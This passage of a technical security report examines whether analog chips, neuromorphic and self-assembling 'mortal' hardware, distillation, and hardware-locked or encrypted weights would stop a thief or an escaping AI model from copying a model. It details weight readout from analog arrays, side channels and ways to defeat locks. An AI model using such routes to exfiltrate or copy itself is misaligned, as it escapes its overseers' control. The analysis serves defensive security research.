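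For Phi-3-mini, which has nearly 4 billion weights, this took 96 older Nvidia V100 GPUs about 230 hours. On school maths, noise alone had reduced the original's score from 79.9% to 58.5%, and the retrained version scored 71.4% despite noise and 8-bit converters. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the same treatment for a trillion-weight model would take around 90,000 H100-hours, or perhaps three times that because simulating the noise slows the main routine. At the rental prices Palisade's researchers quoted, it would cost roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million. A large developer or a government could easily afford this, and would pay only once per model because the training prepares the model for analog errors in general.

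Karfakis and Gupta repeated the comparison under matching conditions. Their version of Phi-3-mini averaged 78.4% without retraining, and the retrained one averaged 79.7%. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid retraining mixture-of-experts models in a different way. They keep the parts that process every token on digital hardware, along with the experts most sensitive to noise, and put the rest on analog arrays. The parts that process every token contain only about 5% to 6% of the weights. They tested this in simulation on models with 7 and 16 billion weights.

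### What a copy costs

As long as somebody keeps the digital file, analog chips are one more kind of hardware that can run the model. Loading the model onto them takes more work than loading it onto a GPU, because the operator has to program every device, work around faulty ones and adjust the converters for the particular chips. On Feng and Ye's cluster, software moves weights from defective columns to spare ones, and a database records which board, chip and block holds each part of the model. That record would be useless on another cluster, which would have different faults.

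Li, Ferro and colleagues describe reprogramming as slow and energy-intensive, and propose writing the base weights once and making later changes through a small adapter on a digital processor. An operator could then update thousands of machines by sending out only the adapter, which for Llama 3.1 8B is the same size as the HC1 adapter described earlier.

The adapters themselves can also be put on analog arrays, as in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026). The paper's simulation placed only the attention matrices from the first six layers of Llama-3-8B on arrays, and noise still cut the model's question-answering score from 48.5 to 31.5. Rescaling the inputs raised the score to 43.9.

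None of this does much to stop a thief, who can take the file and run it on GPUs. A model that its developer has prepared for analog chips may even be slightly easier to run elsewhere. Büchel and Chalas's version of Phi-3-mini averaged 66.6% on digital hardware when they rounded its weights to 4 bits, about the same as on simulated analog chips, because training had made it tolerant of imprecise weights of any kind. Analog chips would also give an escaping model a few more machines to run on, provided it could reach the software that programs and calibrates them.

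The copies would not be identical. When Büchel and Chalas's team simulated ten different sets of programming errors, the original Phi-3-mini's maths score typically varied by about 8 points between sets. Retraining reduced the variation to about 1 point. The original also refused fewer harmful requests with analog noise, 73% on average compared with 82% on digital hardware, while the retrained version refused 81%. Llama-3.2-1B showed no such drop. A developer that had tested a model on GPUs would therefore need to test it again on analog chips, and perhaps on several of them.

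### Reading the weights back

A thief might have access to a chip but not to the digital file used to program it, or a developer might delete the file, hoping to confine the model to its own chips. In either case, security would depend on whether someone could recover the weights from the chip's conductances.

Measuring the weights is easy on a small array. If the inputs to Chip A are 1 and 0, it returns 0.84 and 0.22, the first input's two weights with their programming errors included. Inputs of 0 and 1 return the other two weights, 0.38 and 0.64. An array with 512 rows would need 512 measurements, plus repeats to average out the read noise.

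Engineers already do something similar when they test analog chips. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) describes how a team programmed random weights into each of the chip's 64 cores and sent each core 2,048 random inputs. They then calculated the weights that best explained the outputs:

Ŵ = the matrix W that minimises ‖y − Wx‖

where x stands for the inputs and y for the measured outputs. They wanted to know how much of the chip's error came from badly written weights, but a thief could use the same calculation to extract a model. Some error remained that no set of weights could explain, and this limits how exact the recovered values can be.

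An 8-billion-weight model would fill about 30,000 arrays of 512 by 512 weights. At 2,048 inputs per array, the thief would need about 62 million measurements, which would take 17 hours at an assumed 1,000 per second. Much faster readout is probably possible, since an array takes one such measurement every time it does a multiplication.

The recovered weights would include the chip's programming errors, so they would not match the original file. That hardly matters to a thief, because the chip runs the model with the same errors. Karfakis and Gupta estimate that weights on their simulated devices are effectively accurate to about 4 bits one day after programming, so the thief would not need to measure them much more finely than that. If reading the weights added an independent error as large as the programming error, the total error would grow by a factor of √2 (about 1.4). Further training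 could probably repair some of the damage, as it did for Brown and colleagues' compressed models.

Once the values were in a file, further digital copies would be exact. Errors would accumulate only if someone copied each analog chip from the previous one instead of from a file. After nine such copies with equal, independent errors, the total error would be three times as large as after the first.

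Someone with direct access to the arrays could therefore probably rebuild a working model. There is no sign that anyone has done this with a language model, and large chips might pose new problems, such as drift during a long readout.

#### Who could get that access

An ordinary customer can't choose what goes into an array, because each layer's inputs come from the layer before it. Designers can also block software from reading the weights directly, as *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022) points out. Calibration makes the weights harder to protect. Engineers calibrate an array by sending it known inputs and measuring its outputs, and they may have to repeat this throughout the chip's life because of drift. A manufacturer can disable a hardwired chip's test circuits before shipping it, but probably has to leave some working on an analog chip. An intruder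 who gained control of the calibration software might be able to read out the model remotely.

Removing the circuits that measure individual devices would not be enough to protect an array's weights, because the outputs of the whole array still contain enough information to recover them. *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* (Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to program an array by sending it random inputs and adjusting the devices until its overall outputs are right. The method does not need high-resolution converters that can read a single small conductance, and it improved the accuracy of an image classifier on two real cores.

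A thief would also need to know how the layers fit together. The side-channel study used simulated measurements of a chip's power consumption to work out the type, order and size of a neural network's layers, with no prior knowledge of it. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* covers related attacks on resistive memory, and notes that one set of results still needs testing on arrays with real imperfections. Most of this research concerns image-recognition networks far smaller than a modern language model, whose design would be harder to infer from its power use.

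### Weights that remain without power

Flash, phase-change and resistive memory keep their contents when the power goes off, unlike GPU memory or the memory on a Cerebras wafer. A stolen, discarded or returned analog chip may therefore still contain a working model, unless its owner overwrote the weights first.

*Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) discusses how an attacker who captured a device could read individual weights, either by touching fine probes to the memristor array or by using the surrounding circuits. (A memristor is a device whose resistance depends on past currents, and the term covers the resistive memory in many analog arrays.) The survey is about radio equipment, which an enemy might pick up in the field. A data centre is better guarded, but it still sends out failed parts for repair and disposal.

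Encryption protects a stored file well, but it doesn't work well for an analog array. A digital chip can decrypt a weight just before using it, whereas an analog array multiplies by the conductance physically present in each cell. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) proposes scrambling the order of the rows instead. The chip uses a secret key to send each input to the correct row, and a thief without the key would have the weights but not their correct order. For a 128 by 128 array, the circuit adds 2.3% more transistors and allows about 2¹⁰⁹ keys, far too many to try one by one.

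The simulation measured the circuit's speed and power use with made-up weights and did not include any attacks on it. The scheme would help if someone stole a chip that was switched off and the key was stored elsewhere. It would be much weaker against an intruder on a running machine, because the chip would already have the key. The intruder's test inputs would reach the correct rows, and the outputs would reveal the weights in their proper order.

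*New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) suggests using the chips' own imperfections as a defence. Weights fine-tuned to cancel the converter errors of one particular chip lose a lot of accuracy on a clone with different converter errors. A thief who could also measure the original chip's converters could presumably correct for this.

### How far analog chips are from the largest models

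Li, Ferro and colleagues treat a model with 25.3 million weights as a practical size for the analog chips available to them, and suggest that future chips might support about 300 million. When *Analog Foundation Models* appeared in 2025, researchers had tested noise-tolerant networks on real analog chips only at sizes below 50 million weights. The 16-chip flash cluster is an advance because researchers used it to measure how analog multiplication affects 8-billion-weight models, but digital hardware still performed part of the computation.

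At Wright and colleagues' ceiling of 100 million weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need at least 10,000 chips and Kimi K3 at least 28,000. At 25 million weights per chip, the trillion-weight model would need 40,000. The chips would have to exchange results for every token, which would use up some of the energy that analog computing saves.

Almost no analog hardware is currently large enough to run a copy of a leading model that has escaped or been stolen. Denser memory could change this. Büchel and Chalas's team expects that chips with many stacked layers of memory could hold billions or even trillions of weights, and cites an estimate that they could run mixture-of-experts models with up to a thousand times the energy efficiency of GPUs. Wright and colleagues observe that the incentive to build such chips also grows with model size, because larger models use more resources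 to move weights.

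## Neuromorphic chips and learning that stays in one device

Someone who wants to copy the model on a programmed analog chip can usually look for the file it came from. If a device learned its task directly, that file may never have existed, and the learned settings might be useless on any other device. Most experiments with devices that learn this way use neuromorphic hardware. The term "neuromorphic" is a poor guide to how easily someone could copy a model, because it covers both digital chips that store ordinary numbers and analog circuits that each behave slightly differently.

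### Digital neuromorphic chips

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 is fully digital. Its cores work independently and send each other messages, somewhat like nerve cells, but each connection's strength is an ordinary 8-bit number. According to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), the largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152 chips and room for 128 billion connections. If each connection held one weight, eight of these systems could store a trillion-weight model.

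IBM's NorthPole, another digital research chip, runs modern language models. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that runs three copies of an 8-billion-weight model. Each copy serves 28 users at about 360 tokens a second per user. One copy takes 84 cards, because each chip has only 224 MB of memory for its share of the weights and the cache. The team also worked out a layout for a 120-billion-weight OpenAI model on 440 cards. At the same number of weights per card, a trillion-weight model would need about 3,700 cards, or 13 racks. The engineers train models on other hardware and then load the weights onto the cards, so the owner still has the weights in an ordinary file.

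SpiNNaker2, developed mainly in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processors that run neural networks as software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, July 2026) gives detailed measurements. On the chip, a small language model used 65 millijoules per inference, about an eighteenth of what an Nvidia A100 used, but took eight times as long. A spiking network with 7,859 neurons recognised 92.04% of hand gestures, compared with 94.0% for the original network on an ordinary computer. The chip received only one second of each gesture, while the original network received all of it (about six seconds on average), so the move to the chip may not explain the whole difference.

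Engineers moved the gesture network to the chip through a shared file format, the Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation. *Efficient Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker2 for DVS Gesture Recognition* (2025) explains that the format describes a network without the details of any particular machine. An engineer can therefore train a network in one program and run it on several kinds of chip.

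SpiNNaker2 can also train networks itself, in one case using 31% of the energy per step that a consumer GPU needed. Training on a device doesn't necessarily tie the trained network to it. SpiNNaker2 stores weights as digital numbers in memory, which a connected computer can read over a network cable after training. For a thief or an escaping model, all three chips are much like GPUs, though far less common.

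### Analog neurons and calibration

The neurons on BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, are analog circuits whose voltages imitate those of nerve cells but change about a thousand times faster. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, report that each chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, or connections. They have designed a case for 24 chips and expect to link at least 120, which would give about 15 million synapses in total.

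The first-generation BrainScaleS system was larger, with 384 chips on one 20-centimetre wafer. A wafer has about 44 million synapses, based on figures in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026). *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) reports that this system ran the largest spiking network yet on analog components with individual synapses, a chain of 190 links. Leading language models are much larger. A trillion weights would fill 7.6 million BrainScaleS-2 chips, or twice that many if each weight had to be able to change sign, which takes two synapses.

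Transistors made to the same design come out slightly different. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) explains that each neuron and synapse on the BrainScaleS-2 chip therefore responds differently to the same input. Operators measure the circuits and adjust digital settings to even out their responses. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024), a team calibrated the neurons' firing rates on each chip and stored the results in a database. Calibrating every circuit on the first-generation BrainScaleS wafers took too long, so operators used a single calibration for each wafer and accepted larger errors.

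Reading the weights from a BrainScaleS-2 chip is much easier than reusing them on another. *Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023) notes that the synapses store 6-bit values. All the weights on one chip therefore fit in 98 kilobytes, and someone could copy them exactly and send them over a one-gigabit link in under a millisecond. On a second chip, the same values would drive different neurons, and the network would work well only if that chip had its own calibration. Even calibration may not be enough, since *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) found that it left some variation on the older wafer system, so sensitive networks needed further training on the hardware itself.

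### Hinton's argument

Calibration treats the differences between chips as errors to remove. Hinton proposes letting the learning process exploit them.

In two lecture abstracts from 2023, Hinton writes that keeping software separate from hardware lets a digital program run identically on any suitable machine, but takes a lot of energy and precisely made chips. Engineers designed computers this way so that people could tell them exactly what to do. A computer that learns what to do could instead use low-power analog circuits and take advantage of each circuit's peculiar properties. What it learned would then work only on that device and be lost when the device failed, which is why Hinton calls such computation mortal.

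This kind of computer has to learn without an accurate model of its own circuits. The standard method, backpropagation, requires knowing what each layer does, because it works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The abstract for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's earlier lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), says that the lecture will describe an alternative algorithm, but that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

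Hinton concludes that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, partly because many copies can share what they learn, so he doesn't predict that mortal computers will outcompete them. He also thinks people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence that tried to take control. If a mortal system became that capable, it couldn't escape by sending a working copy of itself as a file, but it could still do harm from the machine it was on.

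#### Whether mortality saves energy

In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Ororbia and Friston argue that general AI may require mortal computers. They acknowledge that giving up copying looks like a disadvantage, but expect large savings in energy and in the cost of making hardware. Much of the energy saving they describe comes from computing where the weights are stored.

A chip can make that saving without being mortal. Programmable analog arrays also compute where the weights are stored, and their owners load the weights from files. The pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023) raises this objection in the comments on *Hinton*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The writer argues that computing in memory would be enough to get the benefits Hinton imagines, and that algorithms designed for mortal hardware should also work on chips that people can copy. Mortality would have to save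 something more, perhaps by allowing the use of cheap devices too irregular to calibrate.

Comparisons with the brain also favour mortal hardware less than they used to. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, divides the brain's power use of about 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute:

20 joules per second ÷ 3.33 words per second = 6 joules per word

Language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips use less energy per word than that. The comparison is crude, since a brain does much else while a person talks, and the GPUs are this efficient only when they serve many users at once. People still have a large advantage in learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a 10-billion-weight model takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. Hardware that learned with as little energy as a brain would be valuable, but nobody has shown that it would have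 to be impossible to copy.

### How a device learns

In one common approach, an ordinary computer trains a physical device in a loop. The device processes an input, and the computer compares the output with the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the weights come to compensate for the device's unchanging faults, because the errors are measured on the real hardware.

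An example with a single weight shows how this ties learning to a device. Suppose the right output for an input of 1 is 0.6, and a fault in device A multiplies everything by 1.2. Training will settle on a stored weight of 0.5, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If someone copies that weight to device B, where a fault multiplies everything by 0.8, the output is 0.4, a third too low.

Anyone who has measured both faults can work out the weight that device B needs:

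0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75

The learning is stuck in device A only if nobody can measure the faults well enough to make this conversion. Measuring them would be much harder in a large network, which could have billions of faults, some of which would affect one another.

#### Training inside an analog array

When an analog array learns, the training circuit changes each conductance with small electrical pulses. A pulse that should raise a weight and one that should lower it often have effects of different sizes. Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, model this as

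new weight = w + Δw − |Δw| × w ÷ τ

where w is the current weight, Δw is the intended change and τ describes how uneven the device is. Let w be 0.5 and τ be 1. An intended increase of 0.1 raises the weight by only 0.05, to 0.55, while an intended decrease of 0.1 lowers it by 0.15, to 0.35. Random ups and downs that should cancel out therefore pull the weight towards zero.

Wu and colleagues prove that standard training on such devices doesn't quite reach the best solution, and they show in simulations that smaller steps don't help. In their analysis, a method called Tiki-Taka removes this lasting error by collecting the changes on a second array before transferring them to the first. They add that copying weights is inefficient on analog hardware, because a large change takes many pulses. Updates also wear the devices out. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* puts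 the limit at roughly a million to a billion cycles, so an array that kept learning would eventually fail.

#### A chip that taught itself Pong

A BrainScaleS-2 prototype learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong without using an outside computer during training. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes how the chip simulated the game, ran a network with 1,024 weights and adjusted those weights itself. Its reward depended on how closely the paddle followed the ball, and it strengthened the connections that had led to higher rewards than expected.

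Electrical noise in the chip made the neurons vary their moves, which let the network discover better ones. A simulation did no better than chance unless it included artificial noise. The chip's neurons also differed in how easily they fired, and training adjusted the weights to match, so some of what the chip learned was about its own circuits. For moves that earned no reward, the correlation between a neuron's learned weights and its firing threshold was 0.76.

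### Moving learned weights to another device

The Pong team tested how much the network depended on particular circuits by randomly reassigning its outputs to different neurons on the same chip. This is roughly what moving the weights to another chip would do. The average reward fell, then rose again after another 50,000 steps of learning. It isn't clear how much the old weights helped, since a network that started from random weights might have learned as much in that time.

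In *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried moving learned weights between physical devices. They used reservoir computing, in which a device transforms a signal in its own fixed way and training changes only the readout, a final layer that interprets the result. Their devices were memristors made from titanium oxide or niobium oxide. Devices of the same design responded so differently that a readout trained on one often failed on another.

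The team then trained a single readout on measurements from several devices, without increasing the total amount of training data. They tested it on another device or set of devices with no recalibration:

| Task and test hardware | Readout trained on one device or set | Readout trained on several |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, three titanium-oxide devices | 28.2%, 67.8% or 81.8% correct | 92.4% correct |
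| Spoken digits, one niobium-oxide device | 13.8% correct | 89.4% correct |
| Predicting a chaotic signal, one titanium-oxide device | Error of 0.270 | Error of 0.174 |
| Predicting a chaotic signal, three titanium-oxide devices | Error of 0.750 | Error of 0.166 |

The 92.4% result is less impressive than it looks because two of the three test devices also appeared, in the same positions, in one of the training sets, so only one device was new. The niobium-oxide result is stronger evidence. A readout trained on one device did little better than guessing among ten digits when used on another, while the shared readout scored slightly higher than the 88% achieved by a readout trained on the test device itself. Sharing a readout therefore did not reduce accuracy, at least on an easy task. The method works best when the new device falls within the range of variation in the training devices.

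Another approach is to make an imperfect copy of a model and then train the copy to compensate for the errors. Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues simulated this in *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025), using an image-recognition model with about 27 million weights. They trained the model digitally, added random errors to represent the move to an analog chip, and then simulated training it on that chip for a simple new task. Errors of up to about 15% made little difference when the model had to distinguish two kinds of image, but with five kinds the limit fell to about 10%. The result was about 2% worse than digital training. Because the limit fell as the task got harder, language models may tolerate less error.

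Better memory devices would reduce the initial error. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) describes a resistive memory chip for both training and inference that can store more than 32 distinguishable levels (5 bits) per device. Its writing error is less than a tenth that of comparable phase-change arrays. The chip could both learn in place and accept a fairly accurate copy of weights from elsewhere.

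All of these networks are tiny, and most of the tasks are easy. But the results show that learned weights can depend on one device and still be of some use on another, and that engineers can train weights to be transferable if they want to.

### Distillation as a way to copy

If nobody can read or transfer the weights, another model can still learn to imitate the device's answers. Hinton compares this to education and calls it slow and painful. A rough calculation gives a sense of how slow. Suppose a mortal model has the equivalent of a trillion weights at 4 bits each, and each sentence it produces carries 100 bits of information:

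10¹² weights × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits

4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 4 × 10¹⁰ sentences

At 30 sentences a second, producing 40 billion sentences would take about 42 years. A thousand parallel streams would finish in 15 days. A developer could get those streams from a digital model by running more copies, but a mortal model has no copies, so a single device would have to produce them all. That may be possible, since some physical computers would be extremely fast. The hypothetical trillion-weight glass rod that Wright and colleagues proposed would take a tenth of a microsecond per pass.

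#### Why the estimate is rough

A student doesn't have to reproduce every bit of its teacher's weights. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a small language model kept most of its knowledge at 1.15 bits per weight. If the same were true here, the single stream would take 12 years, and the thousand streams a little over four days. The student could also start from a published model already trained in grammar, basic facts and programming, so it would need to learn only what the mortal model had learned beyond that.

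The transfer would also be faster if the device reported probabilities for alternative tokens along with each token in its output. If a sentence has 25 tokens and the device gives 8-bit probabilities for the 100 most likely options at each one, that makes 20,000 bits per sentence, 200 times the original assumption. Much of this information would be redundant, so the real gain would be smaller.

The estimate is too optimistic in other ways. Many of the sentences would repeat what the student had already learned. Knowledge of a rare disease or an obscure programming fault might never appear unless someone asked about it, and a thief wouldn't necessarily know what to ask. An imitation could therefore look excellent on common questions but have large gaps.

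#### What experiments suggest

Büchel and Chalas retrained a copy of Phi-3-mini to tolerate noise by teaching it to match the original's predictions on 20 billion tokens, a little over 5 per weight. At the same ratio, a trillion-weight model would need about 5 trillion tokens, or 200 billion sentences, five times as many as estimated above.

But the student started with its teacher's weights, so the experiment shows only that distillation can repair a flawed copy. Building a copy from random weights would presumably take many more tokens, and starting from a good published model might take far fewer.

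Training a trillion-weight student on 5 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. At the speed assumed earlier for compressed models, that is roughly 21 million H100-hours, which would cost $50 million to $85 million at the rental prices Palisade's researchers quoted. A government could pay this, but an escaping model would struggle to find that much money or hardware. A smaller student would be cheaper but probably less capable.

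An egress limit would provide some protection. At 100 characters each, 40 billion sentences take up 4,000 GB, eight times the size of the model's weights stored at 4 bits. With a cap of 10 GB a day, transferring them would take 400 days. But the limit has to let customers' answers through, and a thief with enough customer accounts could collect those answers without breaking in.

The slow transfer also has to succeed only once if the student is digital, because its owner can then copy it exactly, run it on GPUs and publish it. The original device would still be impossible to copy, but much of what it had learned would no longer be confined to it.

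### Reading the device directly

Distillation uses only the model's answers, but someone with the device in a laboratory could learn much more. The gears to ascension expects that the kind of scanning equipment engineers use to examine processors could recover knowledge more precisely than distillation alone. An AI system would then translate the scan into settings for another chip. The copy wouldn't behave exactly like the original, but further distillation could correct many of its errors. Fagbohungbe and colleagues simulated a similar process, but they started from known digital weights.

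Other critics think reading out analog weights is a modest engineering problem that a few hundred specialists might solve in a few years. They suggest that a manufacturer could add electrical connections at a few points inside the network. A second device could then learn to reproduce the signals at each point, which is much easier than inferring the whole network from its final answers. Someone could also vary the inputs slightly, measure how the signals change, and use the results to reconstruct equivalent weights one group at a time.

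These proposals are plausible for hardware with separate layers and accessible connections. The previous section's estimate of 17 hours to measure an 8-billion-weight model assumed that a thief could send chosen inputs to each array. That might be impossible in a dense device that had trained itself, and the device's behaviour might depend on stray currents as well as on identifiable weights. The critics have not tested their methods on such a device, so their estimate of the effort required is a judgement.

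Theory suggests that a digital copy of a mortal model is possible in principle. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that a digital computer can compute anything that a disturbance-tolerant analog computer can. Idealised analog machines seem more powerful only because their designers assume perfect precision. A mortal model that works reliably in a real, noisy device must therefore have a digital equivalent, although it could be hard to find and slow to run.

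#### Devices that assemble themselves

Nanowire networks may be harder to copy than any other hardware. To make one, a researcher puts a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on a surface, where the wires settle into a random tangle. Electrical signals change the conductance of the junctions between wires and can break or reconnect individual wires. Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, note that every device has a unique arrangement. Even with a perfect record of one network, there would be no obvious way to transfer its learned state to another.

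Nanowire networks are still far from running advanced AI. Rager and Webster know of no algorithm that trains a network solely by changing its junctions and wires. They expect engineers to train the network with an external digital computer and then remove the computer, as researchers have done with other physical systems. That computer would have a digital model of the device, which a thief could try to steal.

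They also observe that today's nanowire networks have mainly short-term memory, which makes long-term self-improvement less likely. This limitation reflects an immature technology, and they do not conclude from it that nanowires would be safer than GPUs. They would be more concerned if the networks gained long-term memory or became cheap to manufacture. If hobbyists could make networks from a kit, governments would find it harder to monitor who was developing AI. Even if a trained model could not be copied, people everywhere could then train their own.

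Rager and Webster also answer the objection that safety researchers could study these devices by simulating them on ordinary computers. They reply that large physical systems are often infeasible to simulate, and that even with a perfect simulation, researchers would need new methods to explain what the network was doing. The difficulty of simulation would also slow a thief who wanted to run the device's model on GPUs.

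### Whether developers would accept hardware they can't back up

In the comments on the LessWrong post, a user called nicky asks whether the value of copying a model would outweigh any saving from mortal hardware. Nicky expects mortal computers to be widely used only if they cost several orders of magnitude less than their silicon counterparts.

Mortal hardware, whose learning can't be copied to another device, seems poorly suited to a leading language model. Developers save copies of a digital model during training, so a hardware failure or a bad decision loses them hours or days of work instead of the whole run. They then spread the cost of training over thousands of running copies. A developer with mortal hardware would have to teach every new device separately. If teaching one cost $1 million, equipping a service with a thousand devices would cost $1 billion, even if the devices themselves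 were almost free. The developer would also have to repeat safety testing on each device, since the results for one might not hold for the next.

Small devices are a more promising market because losing a trained model would matter less. A hearing aid or an industrial sensor might need to learn only a few sounds or vibrations, and its owner could retrain a replacement in an afternoon. But such models would pose little danger if they escaped, so confining them to one device would add little safety.

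A developer of large models might instead load a shared digital file onto many analog devices and let each one adapt to its own circuits and users. If a device broke, only its local adjustments would be lost. This approach would preserve most of the convenience of digital models, but someone could still steal the shared file. Only what a device had learned after loading the file would be hard to copy.

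A developer could protect a fully mortal model from hardware failure without creating a portable file by training several devices side by side on the same examples. If one failed, the developer could use the others to teach its replacement. A thief would then have to steal a device or distil the model from one. Training several devices would be expensive, however, and the developer could save money by instead distilling the model once into a digital backup, which a thief could steal like any other file.

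## Locking a digital model to chosen hardware

A developer could store the weights of an ordinary digital model in a form that works only on chips it has chosen. This may be enough to stop a stolen copy from working elsewhere, without exotic hardware. The developer could still back up the model, update it and run thousands of copies.

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) named this idea and gave it a general form in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, though narrower versions already existed. For example, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers that work properly only when the software sets a few of their neurons to secret values, as described in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*. A 2020 scheme trained a network around a secret key held in a trusted chip. Clifford and colleagues instead use existing differences between ordinary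 chips.

### Soft locks

A soft-locked model still runs on unauthorised hardware, but slowly or badly. The method relies on chips supporting different shortcuts. Some chips can skip weights that equal zero, which speeds up a pruned model (one in which engineers have set the least important weights to zero). Others have fast circuits for particular number formats. The developer trains the model to work well at a pruning level or number format that suits the authorised chips, and to fail at another that a thief would want to use.

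For pruning, the training minimises

total loss = L(p₁) + λ × (ε − L(p₂))²

where L(p) measures the model's errors when a fraction p of its weights are zero, p₁ is the permitted level of pruning and p₂ is the forbidden one. The first term is ordinary training. The second grows as the error at the forbidden level moves away from a target, ε, and λ sets how much this counts. Clifford and colleagues set λ to 1 and ε to 5. By the usual measure of loss, a model that guesses evenly among ten answers scores 2.3, so a target of 5 trains the model to be confidently wrong.

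An image classifier locked against 25% pruning got 93% of a ten-category test right at the permitted level and 10%, the same as guessing, at the forbidden level. BERT, a small language model, fell from 93% to 50%, also the same as guessing, on a test with two possible answers. The lock usually barely reduced accuracy for the authorised user, although locking against just 5% pruning lowered one classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

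Locks on number formats were less reliable. One locked classifier scored 90% in a 16-bit format and 18% after conversion to 8-bit integers. But when the team tried to permit 8-bit integers and forbid 8-bit floating-point numbers, the model scored 47% in the permitted format and 41% in the forbidden one, so the lock mainly made the model less accurate for its owner. Shakudo's port of Kimi K3 converted the weights from one 4-bit format to another, so a lock of this kind might not have prevented it.

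A thief can also keep the permitted setting and imitate the missing hardware features in software. On an Nvidia A6000, imitating fast 8-bit arithmetic slowed a 2.7-billion-weight language model from 3,505 to 1,865 tokens a second, a loss that a thief could make up with twice as many GPUs.

Further training can weaken the lock. Classifiers locked against 50% pruning regained most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data, though those locked against 5% or 25% never fully recovered. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy with almost no effort. Clifford and colleagues point out that a thief may not have the training data, but this may not be much of an obstacle with a language model, since Brown and colleagues repaired their compressed models with ordinary text.

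### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key that the software derives from a property of the authorised chip, called its fingerprint. The software measures this fingerprint each time it loads the model. Clifford and colleagues propose three properties that could serve as fingerprints.

The first is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. Nvidia's A100 and RTX 3090 give different counts, but the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 give the same one because they share a processor design. The count has at most 20 bits, which allows about a million keys. At the speeds the team measured, one processor could try every key on a small test model in four days to a month. A thief who knew the method could probably save time by renting one GPU of each common type and measuring its count.

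The tiny rounding errors that make it hard to check a model after moving it to a new chip provide another fingerprint. They matched across GPUs of the same type running the same software version, but changed when the software did, so a routine update could lock out the model's owner.

The third fingerprint comes from SRAM, the fast memory inside the chip. When the chip powers on, each memory cell settles at zero or one, depending partly on small manufacturing differences, so every chip starts with its own pattern. An earlier experiment on Nvidia GPUs found more than 256 bits of usable variation, far too much to guess. Clifford and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, which the software would have to correct.

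The key can encrypt the weights with AES, a standard cipher, or shuffle their order. Either method reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 95.4% to 10%, and the right key restored it to 95.4%. Plain AES makes the key slightly easier to guess, because real weights cluster around zero while a wrong key produces evenly spread numbers, so a thief can reject it without running the model. Shuffling the weights, or reshaping them into an even spread before encrypting them, avoids this problem. The extra protection is useful for a 20-bit key but makes little difference for a 256-bit one.

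Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time for a model with just over 10 million weights. At the same rate, a trillion-weight model would take one processor core between eight hours and three days, or a few minutes if several hundred cores shared the work. This delay occurs only when the model loads.

Once the model is loaded, however, its true weights are in memory, where an intruder who controls the server can copy them. Clifford and colleagues write that none of their mechanisms "on their own provide security", and intend the mechanisms to supplement encryption. They assume that a thief has the locked weights but not the authorised hardware. If the lock accepts any GPU of a popular type, a foreign government or an ordinary cloud customer can easily get authorised hardware.

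A lock tied to a single chip avoids this problem, but if the chip fails, the model is lost, much as it would be on Hinton's mortal computers. The developer can prevent this loss by keeping an unlocked copy, but a thief could then try to steal that copy.

### Encrypted weights and confidential computing

The developer can avoid this choice by encrypting the weights with a random key that doesn't come from any chip. The same key can then unlock the model on a replacement machine. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and an intruder might read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting them only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates even from the operating system.

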